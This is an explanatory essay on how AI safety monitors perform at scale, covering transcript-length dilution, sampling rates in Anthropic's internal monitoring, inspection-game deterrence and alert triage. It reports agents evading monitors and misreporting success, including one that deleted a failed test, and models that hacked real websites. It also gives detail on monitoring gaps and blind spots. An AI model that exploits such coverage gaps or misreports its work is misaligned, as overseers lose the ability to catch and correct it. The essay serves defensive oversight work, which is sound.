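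Some monitors refused to answer, which counts as a failed check, as an empty reply does. One kind of violation involved splitting a large prohibited payment into several smaller ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently treated the request to judge it as a request to help launder money. It refused every such case in records of up to 40,000 tokens and more than three quarters of those in longer records.

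Yang and colleagues' remedy is a ledger, a short list of relevant facts. It separates finding the facts from judging them:

1. The developer chooses a rule to enforce, for example that payments must go to the people the user named.
2. A first model reads the whole record. Its instructions describe it as a neutral log parser and ask it to list the facts that bear on the rule, without judging them.
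3. A second model receives only this list and the safety rules. It compares the facts with the rules and gives a score from 1 to 5.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the head of logistics, a file lists Jake in that role, and the agent pays Olivia. These three facts may be tens of thousands of tokens apart in the record, but they are on neighbouring lines in the ledger, so the mismatch is easy to see.

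With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation beyond 50,000 tokens. All seven Claude models tested improved at spotting payments that broke a restriction. The neutral wording also stopped the refusals, but the ledger sometimes described split payments so blandly that the second model gave them a low score. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder cases.

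The method suits rules that a developer can write down in advance, because each kind of violation needed its own instructions for the first model. It would be less useful against harms nobody had anticipated. The first model still reads the whole record, and the second can't recover any fact the first leaves out. The tests cover one banking task, about a tenth the length of a long coding session.

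*Paranoid Monitors* and *Classifier Context Rot* both describe monitors that get worse at separating harmful from harmless records as the records grow. The papers seem to disagree about the direction of the error, which may be due to differences in the instructions. Yang and colleagues asked for a suspicion score, while Martin and Roger asked for a yes or no and tuned the wording to keep false alarms low.

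### Do newer monitors narrow the gap?

Some newer designs hold up better, at least at moderate lengths. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses two stages, but the second stage keeps the original record. A first model compresses the record into 16 sets of numbers, trained to capture signs of risk. A second model then reads the full record with this summary attached, so it can still find details that the compression lost.

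On the LongSafety benchmark, TRACE's safety rate fell from 79% to 76% as the inputs grew, while the rate for a competing method that updates a fixed-size memory after each step fell from 78% to 55%. Hong and colleagues suggest that such a memory can overwrite an early clue before later steps show why it mattered. They tested inputs of only about 8,000 words, so their results don't show how either method would perform on transcripts fifty times as long.

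Length doesn't affect every model equally, either. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked seven models to compare two runs of the same request and detect whether an assistant had leaked another customer's data. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, average accuracy declined smoothly, but only two of the seven models got worse, by up to 39 points. The others stayed level or improved. A provider therefore has to test the model it plans to use at the lengths it expects, because an average over several models may not describe any of them.

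### Why splitting multiplies false alarms

Splitting an input, which the last section treated as a way round per-request limits, also counters dilution. A harmful passage makes up more of a small piece than of the whole input, so the check has less harmless text to contend with. The usual rule is to flag the input if the check flags any piece. Every piece then gets its own chance of a false alarm. If the check flags a share *f* of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, then for a harmless input of *n* pieces:

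chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With a 1% false-positive rate per piece, a harmless input of 100 pieces has a 63% chance of a false alarm. If 1% of the imaginary service's 10 million daily exchanges were that long, they would produce about 63,000 false alerts a day.

The service can raise the threshold until only 1% of harmless inputs trigger an alarm, but it then misses more harmful pieces. How many more depends on how well the check separates the two. Suppose the scores of harmless pieces follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful pieces follow the same curve shifted up by four standard deviations:

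| Pieces in the input | Harmless inputs flagged at 1% per piece | Per-piece rate needed to flag 1% of harmless inputs | Recall on a harmful piece at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 61% |
| 400 | 98% | 0.0025% | 48% |

A developer who tests the check on single pieces would report 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On inputs of 100 pieces, the service can achieve either of those rates, but not both at once.

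Real errors aren't independent. If a classifier wrongly flags one page of a medical textbook, it will probably flag the next page too, so false alarms are concentrated in fewer inputs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, six guardrails flagged 14% of harmless inputs that fitted in a single piece. If errors were independent, that rate would produce a false alarm on nearly every input of 64 pieces, but the guardrails flagged 35% of them. That is still far too many, and the rate could be higher on ordinary traffic, because the researchers had removed any Wikipedia text that a group of guardrails classified as unsafe.

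A developer can avoid guessing how the errors are related by setting the threshold on whole inputs. The developer collects harmless inputs of realistic length, scores every piece, and keeps the highest score for each input. The threshold is then the score that only 1% of those highest scores exceed. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of security checks for language models, describes this kind of scoring and counts false positives per prompt. But every prompt in its published test fitted into a single piece, so the test didn't show how well the scoring works on split inputs.

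A threshold set at one input length may not suit others. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) examined detectors of AI-written text, using a threshold set to give 5% false positives on 200-token passages. On 10-token passages, the same threshold gave 29% false positives with one detector and 1% with another. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average back to 5% in every case, but didn't make the detectors any better at catching AI-written text. These passages are much shorter than a contract, and the task is different, but the rate rose with one detector and fell with the other, so a developer has to measure the effect of length on each detector.

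Splitting can still be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues tested a version that checks the whole input first. If that check finds nothing, it splits the input into pieces whose size depends on the input's length. They measured performance with F1, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are real. On the longest inputs, splitting raised the average F1 of six guardrails from 40 to 79 out of 100, but required processing about three times as many tokens.

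Some of that gain came from flagging more inputs of every kind. Across all lengths, the false-positive rate rose from 17% to 29%. F1 understates this problem because more than half of the test inputs were harmful. If only 1 in 100,000 inputs were harmful, a check that flags 29% of harmless inputs would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. A fairer test would reset the thresholds so that both versions flagged the same share of harmless inputs, then compare recall.

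Chen and colleagues also tried sharpening the attention of the parts of each guardrail that respond most to harmful passages. This method processed less than twice as many tokens as a single check and caused fewer false alarms than splitting, but its average gain across five benchmarks was 13 points, compared with 22 for splitting. It also requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed commercial service can't use it.

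Neither remedy helps much when the harm comes only from several steps combined, because a check that reads one piece at a time has nothing to flag if each piece is harmless by itself.

### How spam filters coped with padding

Lowd and Meek described in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) how spammers added harmless words to their messages to lower the spam score. In preliminary trials, they found that frequent retraining was an effective defence, especially when the newest examples counted for more.

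*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) summarises a larger test from the same period, in which Webb and colleagues ran four spam filters on about a million emails. The filters reached up to 98% accuracy on ordinary mail but only 50% to 75% when the spam was padded with portions of legitimate messages. Training the filters on an equal mix of ordinary and padded mail, with all the padded messages labelled as spam, improved their accuracy on padded mail.

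Jorgensen and colleagues instead split each email into parts and treated it as spam if at least one part was spam. They tried four ways of making the parts. One sorted a message's words into three groups (typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail, and neutral), so that the padding and the sales pitch tended to land in different groups. The split filter withstood padding better than the same kind of filter applied to whole messages. It also learned from labels on whole emails, so its training took account of how the parts combined, whereas training a classifier on separate short texts does not.

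Retraining worked better for these filters than fine-tuning did for GPT-4.1. One reason may be that the filters mostly counted words, so when spammers padded their messages in similar ways, retraining could capture the pattern. Email providers also received a steady supply of new spam, some of it labelled by their users. A company monitoring coding agents has few real attacks to learn from and has to invent most of its examples. Martin and Roger's trials suggest that a model can learn too narrowly from invented examples.

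## How much does checking a random sample catch?

Splitting inputs and rereading transcripts take extra computation, so a provider that can't do this for every request may check a random sample instead. How much the sample catches depends mainly on how often the harmful conduct occurs.

Suppose a service picks each exchange for checking with probability *p*, the sampling rate. A harmful exchange stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *p*. If a user makes *n* harmful requests and the service decides about each one separately, all of them stay out with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Therefore:

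chance of examining at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Sampling rate | 1 harmful act | 10 acts | 100 acts | 1,000 acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A monitor can still miss a harmful act that it examines. The chance that it flags at least one harmful act comes from the same formula with *p* × *r* in place of *p*, where *r* is the monitor's recall. With 90% recall, the chance of flagging at least one of ten harmful acts falls from 40% to 37% at a 5% sampling rate, and from 94% to 92% at a 25% rate.

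If a service examines a random fraction *p* of all acts, it has a 95% chance of examining at least one of a user's harmful acts once the user has committed about 3/*p* of them. That is about 60 harmful acts if the service examines 5% of acts, and 1,500 if it examines 0.2%. At 0.2%, the first harmful act it examines is on average the user's 500th, so the user could do a lot of damage before the service has anything to investigate.

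### What a sample is good at measuring

Sampling works well for estimating how common something is, because the precision depends on how many items a provider checks and hardly at all on its total traffic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained severe cases of an agent evading a monitor, and around 2% contained severe cases of an agent misrepresenting its success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

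The usual margin of error for a share *q* found in a random sample of *m* items is about 2 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*m*). For 8,600 sessions and a share of 2%, that is 0.3 percentage points, whether the service has a million sessions or a billion. The 2% may not hold elsewhere, because Zhang's sessions came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. But a provider could get an equally precise figure for its own traffic at modest cost.

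The same number of checks reveals little about much rarer conduct. On the imaginary service from the earlier sections, 100 of the 10 million daily exchanges are harmful. A random sample of 8,600 would contain none of them on about eleven days out of twelve. A provider that finds no harmful exchanges in *m* checks can be 95% confident only that the true share is below about 3/*m*. For 8,600 checks, that limit works out to about 3,500 harmful exchanges a day, 35 times the actual number.

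Sampling is weakest against a single severe act, such as an agent deleting a company's only backup. The chance of flagging the act is the sampling rate multiplied by the monitor's detection rate, so a mediocre monitor that reads everything can catch it more often than a perfect one that reads only a sample. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that one of its internal monitors flagged 72% of invented examples of misaligned reasoning. At that rate, the monitor would catch a single act 72% of the time if it read everything, while a flawless monitor with a 25% sampling rate would catch it 25% of the time. Over ten separate acts, the two monitors would be almost equally likely to catch at least one.

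### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the document the security blog was commenting on, has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of its own models. It describes the monitoring in mid-July 2026, before Anthropic widened its coverage in August. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a shortened version of the main passage.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
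|---|---|---|
| Extended-reasoning outputs from the most common agent tools | Output only | 100% |
| Extended-reasoning outputs with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads prompts also receives everything the output-only monitor flags. Some internal use falls outside both.

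For coding agents, a 25% sampling rate covers more than 25% of actions. An agent's prompt normally includes a record of its earlier steps, so a monitor that samples a later step can also see what came before. If ten more eligible steps follow an action, the monitor has eleven opportunities to see it, and the probability that it does is 1 − 0.75^11, or about 96%. According to the security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, roughly half the tokens from agent tools reached this monitor at some point. At a 0.2% sampling rate, this effect helps much less, and it would take about 350 steps to give the monitor an even chance of seeing the action.

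A monitor is more likely to miss an action when it reads it somewhere in a long transcript than when it checks it as it happens, because of the dilution described in the previous section. In Anthropic's April tests, which used 20 hard attacks from MonitorBench, the monitor flagged 87% of attempts without padding and 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came first. With another 200,000 harmless tokens after the attack, it flagged 32%. Anthropic notes that the last test is less like its real setup, where the monitor runs many times during one transcript.

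A flagged transcript goes through a second automated stage before a person sees it, so *r* must be the combined recall of both stages. In April, the second stage discarded 95% of the flags from the prompt-reading monitor. When Anthropic mixed five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four of them. With a 25% sampling rate, 90% recall in the first stage and 80% in the second, the chance that at least one of ten separate acts reaches a person is 86%. Thezvi reads the August figures less favourably, as showing that the second stage lost most of the true positives in two tests. If the second stage keeps only 40% of true positives, the chance falls to 61%.

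GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the fraction of outputs they monitor and the fraction of test attacks that reach human review. An outsider needs both figures to do this calculation.

### The cybersecurity incidents

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to the security blog's commentary, all of these incidents happened on traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 separate actions against real targets on the internet. If each action had been a single request, a 0.2% sample would have had about a 3% chance of including at least one of them.

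The models in these incidents were working on security exercises in environments with access to the real internet, and were not trying to exhaust monitoring. The UK institute had allowed this access deliberately. In other tests the access was a mistake, and Anthropic believes those incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

A small random sample can reveal a common problem but will usually miss a rare one. Thezvi cites 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended internet access, including three in which it hacked real websites. A random 0.2% sample would have included about 280 of these occasions, but would have had only a 0.6% chance of including any of the three hacks.

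Even so, Anthropic noticed the open access only when it searched its stored records, a search that eventually covered about 481 million transcripts (Stan 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The monitor may have missed the fault because it examined some of these runs but wasn't checking for it, or because it never received them. According to Anthropic's April update, its offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations, so the real sampling rate for these runs may have been below 0.2%.

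### When harmful acts are not independent

The formula assumes that every harmful act is sampled independently and at the same rate. If the commentary is right about where the incidents happened, this assumption failed without anyone planning it, because one kind of work was concentrated in traffic that was sampled at a low rate.

The average share of traffic a company examines is a poor guide to how much it will catch. Suppose a company examines 25% of one half of its traffic and 0.2% of the other half, an average of 12.6%. If ten harmful acts are scattered at random over all the traffic, the company has a 74% chance of examining at least one. If all ten are in the half sampled at 0.2%, it has a 2% chance.

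In April, Anthropic argued that its missing coverage was probably closer to "a fixed reduction in classifier recall" than to a weakness Mythos Preview would exploit. Its evidence was that its models, when asked to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, didn't mention the known ones. This is reason to doubt that Mythos Preview would deliberately avoid the monitor, but harmful acts can also cluster by accident. Anthropic also acknowledged that its monitoring relied significantly on obscurity.

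The chance of catching harm also depends on whether a service samples individual acts or whole sessions. If one session contains all ten harmful acts, sampling sessions at 5% gives a 5% chance of examining any of them, compared with about 40% if each act is sampled independently at the same rate. But when that session is sampled, the monitor gets all ten acts together, so session sampling is a better choice when no single step looks harmful.

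A monitor's mistakes may also be related. If it misses one harmful act, it may miss every similar act for the same reason. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall because it always recognises nine out of ten kinds of harmful act and never recognises the tenth. It won't flag an act of the tenth kind, however often someone repeats it. A tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found evidence of such a blind spot. The monitor flagged almost none of the attempts that used the tester's best strategy.

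Anthropic's case for relying on offline monitoring also depends on a misaligned model making several attempts. If a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks independently with probability *a* on each, the chance of exactly one attack is:

*n* × *a* × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − 1)

If a model has *n* independent opportunities to attack and attacks at each with probability *a*, the chance that it attacks exactly once is highest when *a* = 1/*n*, and even then is only about 37% for large *n*. Anthropic concludes that the model is more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice.

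That is correct, but "never" accounts for much of the total. At *a* = 1/*n*, the chances are about 37% for no attack, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more. Among the cases with any attack, 58% have only one. A second attack also adds much to the chance of detection only if the sampling rate is high. A perfect monitor has a 44% chance of catching at least one of two independent attacks at a 25% sampling rate, but only a 0.4% chance at a 0.2% rate. The argument is much stronger for models that would attack dozens of times on well-covered traffic than for a model that would attack once or twice.

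### How sampling distorted network monitoring

Operators of large computer networks have long faced a similar choice. Their routers handle too many packets (the small units in which data travels) to record every one, so operators often record a sample.

In *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?*, Mai, Chuah and colleagues (2006) measured how sampling affects the detection of attacks. They took packet records from a major internet provider's backbone, sampled them in four ways, and ran three detectors on the results. One detected unusual changes in traffic volume, and the other two detected port scans, in which a machine tries many addresses or entry points to find one that responds. All four sampling methods made all three detectors worse, by varying amounts.

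Sampling can also create false alarms, as Mai, Sridharan and colleagues (2006) found in *Impact of Packet Sampling on Portscan Detection*. Many connections in a port scan contain only about one packet, while ordinary connections usually contain more. A sample may pick up just one packet from an ordinary connection, making that connection look like part of a scan. In a random sample of one packet in ten, about 60% of the ten-packet connections that appear at all appear as a single packet. In a sample of one in a hundred, about 96% do.

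One of the four methods in the first study kept or dropped whole connections, which avoids this distortion. That method still made detection worse, probably because a scan is a pattern across many connections and the sample leaves out most of them.

An AI monitor can be misled if it sees only isolated exchanges. An agent's email may look unauthorised if the user gave permission twenty messages earlier and the monitor can't see that message. Sampling whole sessions keeps the permission and the email together. Sampling whole accounts also preserves patterns that span several sessions, but leaves every exchange from unsampled accounts unexamined.

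Other network research was less discouraging about detecting widespread attacks from samples. Brauckhoff, Tellenbach and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Packet Sampling on Anomaly Detection Metrics*, used traffic records from the outbreak of Blaster, a worm that spread between Windows computers in 2003. Sampling badly distorted counts of connections, but it did not distort the size of the anomaly in packet and byte counts. Measures of how traffic was distributed, such as across addresses, still revealed the outbreak even when a fairly small share of packets was sampled.

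Alikhanov and colleagues (2022) tested newer, machine-learning detectors in *Investigating the Effect of Traffic Sampling on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Approaches*. The study did not exactly replicate the 2006 work, but it similarly found that short malicious connections were likely to go unnoticed even when the sample included one packet in ten. The sampling formula predicts both results, because a worm outbreak generates an enormous number of packets while a short intrusion generates only a few.

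### What sampling rate would deter misuse?

A sample that misses most violations may still discourage people from attempting them. Ticket inspectors check only a fraction of passengers, but most people buy a ticket if the fine is large enough.

Suppose a violator gains *g* from each violation that the service misses and loses *L* from one that it catches. If the service checks a fraction *p* of violations and recognises all those it checks, the expected profit from a violation is:

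(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

This falls to zero when *p* = *g*/(*g* + *L*). Below that rate, violations pay on average.

| Loss if caught, as a multiple of the gain | Sampling rate at which violations stop paying |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 499 | 0.2% |
| 4,999 | 0.02% |

If the service checks a random 5% of actions, a violator gets away with 19 violations on average before the service catches one. A loss 19 times the gain from one violation cancels the gains from all 19. An employee who would lose a career over a small breach may well face a loss that large.

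Someone who can open a new account in a few minutes loses almost nothing when banned. If a replacement account costs a hundredth of what a harmful answer is worth, the provider would have to check 99% of requests to make violations unprofitable, even with perfect recall. With 90% recall, it would have to check 110%, which is impossible. The provider would do better to make accounts harder to replace, for example by verifying identities, or to reduce the gain by blocking harmful answers before the user receives them. Harder sign-up doesn't help with stolen accounts, because the real owner bears most of the loss.

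Rising traffic also weakens deterrence. If traffic doubles and the monitoring budget stays the same, a 5% sampling rate falls to 2.5%. The loss needed to deter a violation then rises from 19 times the gain to 39 times.

### What inspectors learned from game theory

Researchers call this kind of problem an inspection game. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed one in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). In his version, an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over several periods, and the other side can break the agreement once, in a period of its choice.

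In the smallest interesting case, an inspector can make one visit in two periods. Suppose the violator gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 for complying. If the inspector always visits in the same period, the violator acts in the other. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period with probability one third and otherwise save the visit for the second. The violator then expects to gain one third whether it acts in the first period or waits.

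The violator still profits because it can see when the inspector's budget has run out. A service with a fixed number of daily checks has a similar problem if it uses them on the first traffic to arrive. Independent sampling avoids this. If the inspector decided each period's visit by a coin toss, there would still be one visit on average, but the violator's expected gain would fall to zero. The inspector would sometimes make two visits and sometimes none. A treaty might not allow that variation, but it matters little to a service that samples thousands of exchanges a day.

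A main topic of the survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) is what happens when the inspector can announce a plan and commit to it. Without a commitment, an inspector who sees no violations is tempted to save money by checking less, and violations become profitable again. An inspector who announces a high enough checking rate and keeps to it can remove the incentive to violate, without revealing which items will be checked.

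This result suggests that a provider could safely publish one sampling rate for all its traffic, if the rate was high enough to deter violators. Rates that vary widely between kinds of traffic are much harder to publish safely, because a violator could choose the kind checked least.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds punishment to the problem. It models organisations such as hospitals, which have to find employees who look at personal records without a good reason. The auditor decides how to divide inspections among possible targets and how severe the punishment should be. Severe punishment deters more but also harms the organisation, so the harshest policy isn't always the best.

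For an AI service, much of the harm from heavy penalties comes from false alarms. Most alerts are false, so a provider that closed an account after every alert would mostly punish innocent users. It can safely impose a heavy penalty only after a more careful review, which uses more of the monitoring budget.

### Do violators calculate like this?

These models assume that violators know the sampling rate and what they stand to gain or lose, and choose the option with the best average outcome for themselves. Real people fit these assumptions only roughly. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested an inspection game in the laboratory, in which a worker could shirk and an employer could pay to inspect. Theory predicted that fines would reduce shirking, but that bonuses for workers found working when inspected would increase it, because employers would inspect less.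 Fines did work better than bonuses, but the study found no evidence that bonuses increased shirking.

The formula also implies that a provider can make up for any cut in the sampling rate by increasing the penalty. A 5% sampling rate with a loss of 19 times the gain should deter as well as a 50% rate with a loss equal to the gain. Research on crime gives reason to doubt this. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of punishment. If AI users behave similarly, a very low sampling rate will deter less than the table implies, even when the penalty is large. Users also respond to what they think the sampling rate is, and few have any idea of the actual rate.

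Users differ greatly in how much they value an answer compared with keeping their account. The risk of losing an account may stop someone who asks for dangerous instructions out of curiosity, but the same sampling rate may have no effect on someone who seriously intends to make a weapon and values the answer far more than the account. The provider has far more reason to worry about the second person.

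Deterrence is even harder to apply to AI agents. An agent that deletes files by mistake isn't weighing a gain against a penalty. For a misaligned model, nobody knows what values *g* and *L* should take, or whether the model would respond to them as a person might. Providers can still use random samples to learn how often their agents misbehave, but it would be unwise to rely on them to deter harmful acts.

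## What happens when alerts arrive faster than people can read them?

People still have to read many of the alerts, however a provider chooses what to check. The imaginary service from the earlier sections runs its check on all 10 million daily exchanges and gets 10,090 alerts, of which 90 are real. If its reviewers can read 500 alerts a day and choose them at random, they read about 5% of the alerts and find four or five of the 90 real ones.

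Doubling the false alarms roughly halves the number of harmful exchanges that reviewers find. With 20,000 false alerts instead of 10,000, the same 500 reviews cover 2.5% of the alerts and find about two harmful exchanges. The classifier still flags 90 harmful exchanges a day, so a provider that tracks only the classifier's recall won't notice the change.

The unread alerts also pile up. When more alerts arrive than reviewers can read, the queue doesn't settle at some longer length. It grows every day by the difference:

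backlog after *t* days = (arrivals a day − reviews a day) × *t*

Here the backlog grows by 9,590 alerts a day. After 30 days it is 287,700, and reviewers working through it in order would reach the newest alert about 575 days later.

A team that normally keeps up with its alerts can fall far behind after a short burst. If reviewers can read 500 alerts a day and 450 arrive on an ordinary day, they have time for only 50 more. A single day with 5,000 extra alerts would then take them more than three months to clear.

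### What to do with alerts nobody can read

A provider can keep every alert and read them in order, delete alerts that have waited too long, or read a random sample and close the rest. In each case reviewers read only 500 alerts a day, so on average they find no more than four or five real ones a day. The choice affects which alerts go unread and how long the others wait.

Keeping every alert means nobody decides to ignore one, but the delay soon makes the reviews useless. On day 60, reviewers would be reading alerts from day 3. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, then from about day 32 every alert they open will be about a conversation that has already been deleted.

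An expiry date limits how long an alert can wait for review, but if alerts expire after a week and reviewers start with the oldest, everything they read is almost a week old. If they start with the newest, they read new alerts sooner but may never reach one that arrived just before a busy spell.

Random sampling keeps reviews prompt and gives every alert the same chance of being reviewed. It also lets the provider estimate how many real alerts it is missing. If reviewers find 5 real alerts in a random 500, the day's 10,090 probably contain about 100, although anything from about 30 to 240 is plausible. But the provider closes the other 95% of its alerts without review, knowing that some of them are real.

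Merging related alerts reduces the number to read before anyone has to make these choices. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, grouped about 1.59 million test alerts by machine, alert type and five-minute window, which left 47,064 records, a 34-fold reduction. A team reading 500 records a day would still need 94 days to get through them.

### How well do people judge the alerts they read?

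The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise every real alert they open. Research on security operations centres, whose staff watch company networks for break-ins, gives reasons to doubt this. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 analysts and interviews with 21 practitioners from seven centres. In the survey, 14 analysts agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion-detection systems overwhelming.

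The 99% in the title is one interviewee's figure. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of it to "benign triggers", alarms that correctly match a rule but have an innocent explanation, so it doesn't mean that the tools were wrong 99% of the time. One centre had a customer that sold drop tables, a type of furniture. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. At another centre, analysts investigated a surge of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

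An AI service faces the same problem when a vaccine researcher asks about a dangerous virus. The classifier may be right about the subject, and a more accurate one might also flag the exchange. To close the alert, a reviewer needs to know who the user is and why they are asking, and the text may not include either.

Interviewees described checking alarms as tedious, and Alahmadi and colleagues warn that too many alarms make people distrust and ignore them. They cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Security staff had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically.

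These interviews record what analysts think of their tools, not how often they judge an alarm correctly. The sample is also small and not random. Alahmadi and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, which found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem.

A provider could test its reviewers, but it would learn little from their overall accuracy because nearly all alerts are false. On the imaginary service, a reviewer who closed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time but miss all 90 real ones.

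### Approving an agent's actions

People who use AI agents also review alerts, in the form of requests for permission to run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they seem to review some decisions more carefully than others.

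Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

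Anthropic was studying its own product, and people might do better in real work, because the testers weren't risking their own files and knew that someone was evaluating them. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop over a session, since people who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth request. Anthropic also doesn't report the share of safe commands that auto mode blocked, which a fair comparison would need. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these objections probably don't reverse the result.

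Many users have stopped reading permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 5% of active command-line users have written a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have rules that Anthropic considers almost as broad.

Even in auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress. Someone who has seen few requests that day may pay more attention than someone on their sixtieth, but even early in a session the testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands.

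### What repeated login prompts taught security teams

Sometimes an attacker creates the requests, hoping the user will tire of them. Many companies protect accounts with an app that asks the user to approve each login on their phone. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes in *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) how someone who has stolen a password can trigger login prompts repeatedly until the user approves one by accident, out of annoyance, or because they assume it is genuine.

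CISA recommends number matching as a stopgap. The login screen displays a number that the user has to type into the app to approve the login. A user who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the request just to make the prompts stop. Sending more prompts doesn't help the attacker, because each has a new number.

CISA prefers login methods that also resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks the user into giving away login details. It also advises companies to investigate every prompt a user denies, because the prompt appears only after someone has entered the correct password. A denied prompt is therefore much more likely than most alerts to be real.

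Number matching wouldn't solve the problem with AI agents. It works for logins because the person approving the login can't see the attacker's screen, but someone supervising an agent is already looking at the right screen and could copy a number for a dangerous command as easily as for a safe one. The idea of requiring some relevant knowledge for approval, instead of relying on people to stay alert, does carry over to agents.

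### Which alerts should reviewers read first?

Most classifiers produce a score, so a review team can read the highest-scoring alerts first instead of reading at random. Suppose the scores follow the bell curves from the earlier example about splitting inputs, adjusted to fit this check's 90% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate. The 500 highest-scoring alerts would then contain about 67 of the 90 real ones, compared with four or five in 500 alerts chosen at random.

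Real scores may separate alerts much less well. *CT0* also tested whether its model could rank 47,064 alert records for a team able to read a quarter of them. The model's top quarter contained only 6.0% of the records linked to attacks. A random quarter would have contained about 25%, and a quarter chosen by a simple rule based on the number of alerts in each record contained 42.4%. The model's input included little beyond the type of alert and a rough count, so the result doesn't rule out ranking with better information. But a provider should compare any ranking with a random order before trusting it.

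Different ranking methods can also put different alerts at the top. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) compared three ways of choosing which alerts to escalate, using 74,909 real alerts that analysts had already labelled, and found that the methods prioritised largely different groups. A team that uses only one ranking will therefore probably miss some alerts that another would have put near the top.

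### Why a fixed order is predictable

Reading the highest-scoring alerts first works best when nobody is adapting to it, as with an agent that makes honest mistakes. An attacker who knows the order can choose an attack whose alerts always end up at the bottom of the list. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, studied this problem with advice from the US Air Force, whose systems produce millions of alerts a day, with thousands left after automatic screening. They propose choosing which alerts to read at random, with better odds for the ones that matter most.

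A small example shows how. A team has 1,000 alerts and time to read 500. Half are high-priority, where a missed attack costs 10, and half are low-priority, where it costs 4. If the team reads a share *p* of the high-priority alerts and *q* of the low-priority ones, its expected loss is:

- 10 × (1 − *p*) from a high-priority attack
- 4 × (1 − *q*) from a low-priority attack

The attacker knows *p* and *q* and picks whichever attack harms the team more. Because the groups are equal in size and the team can read half of all the alerts, *p* + *q* = 1.

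| Policy | High-priority alerts read | Low-priority alerts read | Expected loss from the attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest priority first | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| Same chance for every alert | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Optimised odds | 71% | 29% | 2.9 |

The best policy makes both attacks equally damaging to the team, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between them. The team can publish these percentages, as with the announced checking rates in the last section.

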